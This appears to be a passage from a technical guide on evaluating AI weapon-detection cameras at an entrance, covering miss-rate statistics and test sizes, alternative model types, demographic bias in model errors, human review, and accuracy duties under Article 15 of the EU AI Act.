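Once the camera is running, false alarms are easy to count because a guard sees each one. A rise from about 100 a day to 130 is more than chance would normally produce, and may mean that the light, the clothing or the software has changed. Missed handguns raise no alarm, and checking a random sample of the pictures without alarms hardly helps, because a sample of 1,000 would include a missed handgun only about once in 200 checks. To measure misses, the operator has to keep sending staged handguns past the camera. These tests also show whether the guards still look carefully after a hundred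 harmless pictures.

### How many handguns to test

If a system misses a share $m$ of handguns, the chance that it catches all of $n$ test handguns is $(1-m)^n$. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of catching all 300 is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A perfect result on 300 pictures therefore rules out a miss rate much above 1% with 95% confidence, but can't show that the rate is lower. The same calculation for other test sizes gives:

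| Handgun pictures, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A useful approximation for anything but very small tests is 3 divided by the number of pictures.

Few systems will catch every handgun. To support the claim that it catches at least 95% of them, a system can miss at most 8 of 300. A system that catches exactly 95% would miss about 15 and usually fail. The test should work this way because the operator can't distinguish that system from a slightly worse one. A system with a true miss rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time.

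These numbers assume that the pictures are independent. Three hundred consecutive frames of one person holding one pistol provide little more evidence than a single picture. The calculation also applies separately to each situation. If the 300 pictures are divided equally among six ways of carrying a handgun, a perfect score on the 50 where the gun is half-hidden is still consistent with a true miss rate of almost 6% in that situation.

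The operator will have to stage nearly all of the 300, and a larger sample won't correct for bad staging. Ordinary visitors are plentiful, so one day's 10,000 pictures are enough to estimate a 1% false-alarm rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, though they cover only that day's weather and visitors.

### Comparing the alternatives

A contrastive model with typed labels needs almost no preparation, which makes it attractive for a first trial. That advantage has largely gone once the operator has collected hundreds of labelled pictures for the acceptance test, and other methods can use such pictures too. To compare the candidates fairly, the operator should run them all on the same test pictures, set each one's threshold to give the same number of false alarms, and count the handguns each one misses.

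An operator can keep the image tower and train a small classifier on its embeddings, using labelled local pictures instead of typed labels. On the fire and smoke scenes in *SAFIRE*, such a classifier reached an F1 of 0.79 when trained on 30% of the data and 0.63 when trained on 7%. The best-balanced model with typed labels reached 0.70. In Tang and Jacob's tests of human posture, training a classifier on Meta CLIP 2's embeddings raised accuracy from 68.8% with typed labels to 74.0%, but doing the same with OpenAI's CLIP lowered it from 71.2% to 67.0%. Each of their test splits had fewer than 30 photographs, so neither difference is strong evidence.

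This is probably the first alternative to try. It needs almost no extra computation, and it can learn what "no handgun" looks like from pictures of harmless objects, which typed labels describe poorly. It can't use any detail that the image tower doesn't represent, and the operator has to retrain it to add a class.

**A supervised detector.** An object detector learns from pictures in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. It searches the picture region by region and can point to a small gun, while a contrastive model normally reduces the whole scene to one vector. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a system whose developers trained their own weapon detector because they found no public one robust enough for surveillance. They put firearms, knives and blunt objects in a single class because all three trigger the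 same alert. To reduce false alarms, they also trained it on pictures of hand-held objects that look like weapons, which they labelled as background.

For a fixed hazard such as a handgun, a detector is usually the better fit, but it needs far more labelling and recognises only what its developers labelled. The operator can also combine the two methods. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* describes a system that first classifies each whole video as containing a gun or not, then runs a detector only on videos that seem to contain one. This saves computing, but if the first stage misses a gun, the detector never runs on that video.

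The operator can show the picture to a **text-generating model** and ask whether it contains a handgun. GPT-4V had the highest overall score in *UnsafeBench*, at 0.71, but its score fell to 0.61 with a less detailed question. Checking 1,000 images took 50 minutes and cost about \$20. At that rate, a day's pictures from the entrance would take over eight hours and cost about \$200. Newer models are likely to be better and cheaper, so these figures are a reason to measure cost and speed, not to rule the method out.

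The other problems persist in newer tests. *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) reports that several text-generating models detected violence well in one set of surveillance videos without any training on it, but did worse on another set. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compares GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. Accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons with basic prompts, but in none with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Overall accuracy was about the same with either kind of prompt, so someone who chose the prompt by overall accuracy alone would have missed the differences between groups.

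Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that ordinary supervised classifiers also miss disease more often in under-served groups of patients. Switching from a contrastive model to another method therefore doesn't remove the need to measure errors by group.

**Human review.** The radiologists in Yang and colleagues' comparison had smaller gaps between groups than the model did, which is a good reason to keep people involved. But someone who spent five seconds on each of the entrance camera's 10,000 daily pictures would need almost 14 hours a day to find one handgun. Reviewing only the alarms is feasible, but it can't recover handguns that the system missed. If the guard also wrongly dismisses 5% of the handguns the system flags, the camera and the guard together catch about 90%.

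### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their life. The provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The system must also withstand errors and faults as far as possible, and where appropriate the provider must take measures against manipulated inputs and poisoned training data.

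These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, and the later one to AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, which includes much diagnostic software for X-rays. A camera that looks only for objects isn't clearly on the list, so its operator should get legal advice on its installation.

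Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy. A supplier could declare 95% accuracy measured on a balanced set of clear photographs, and the buyer would still have to find out how many half-hidden handguns the system misses at the entrance.
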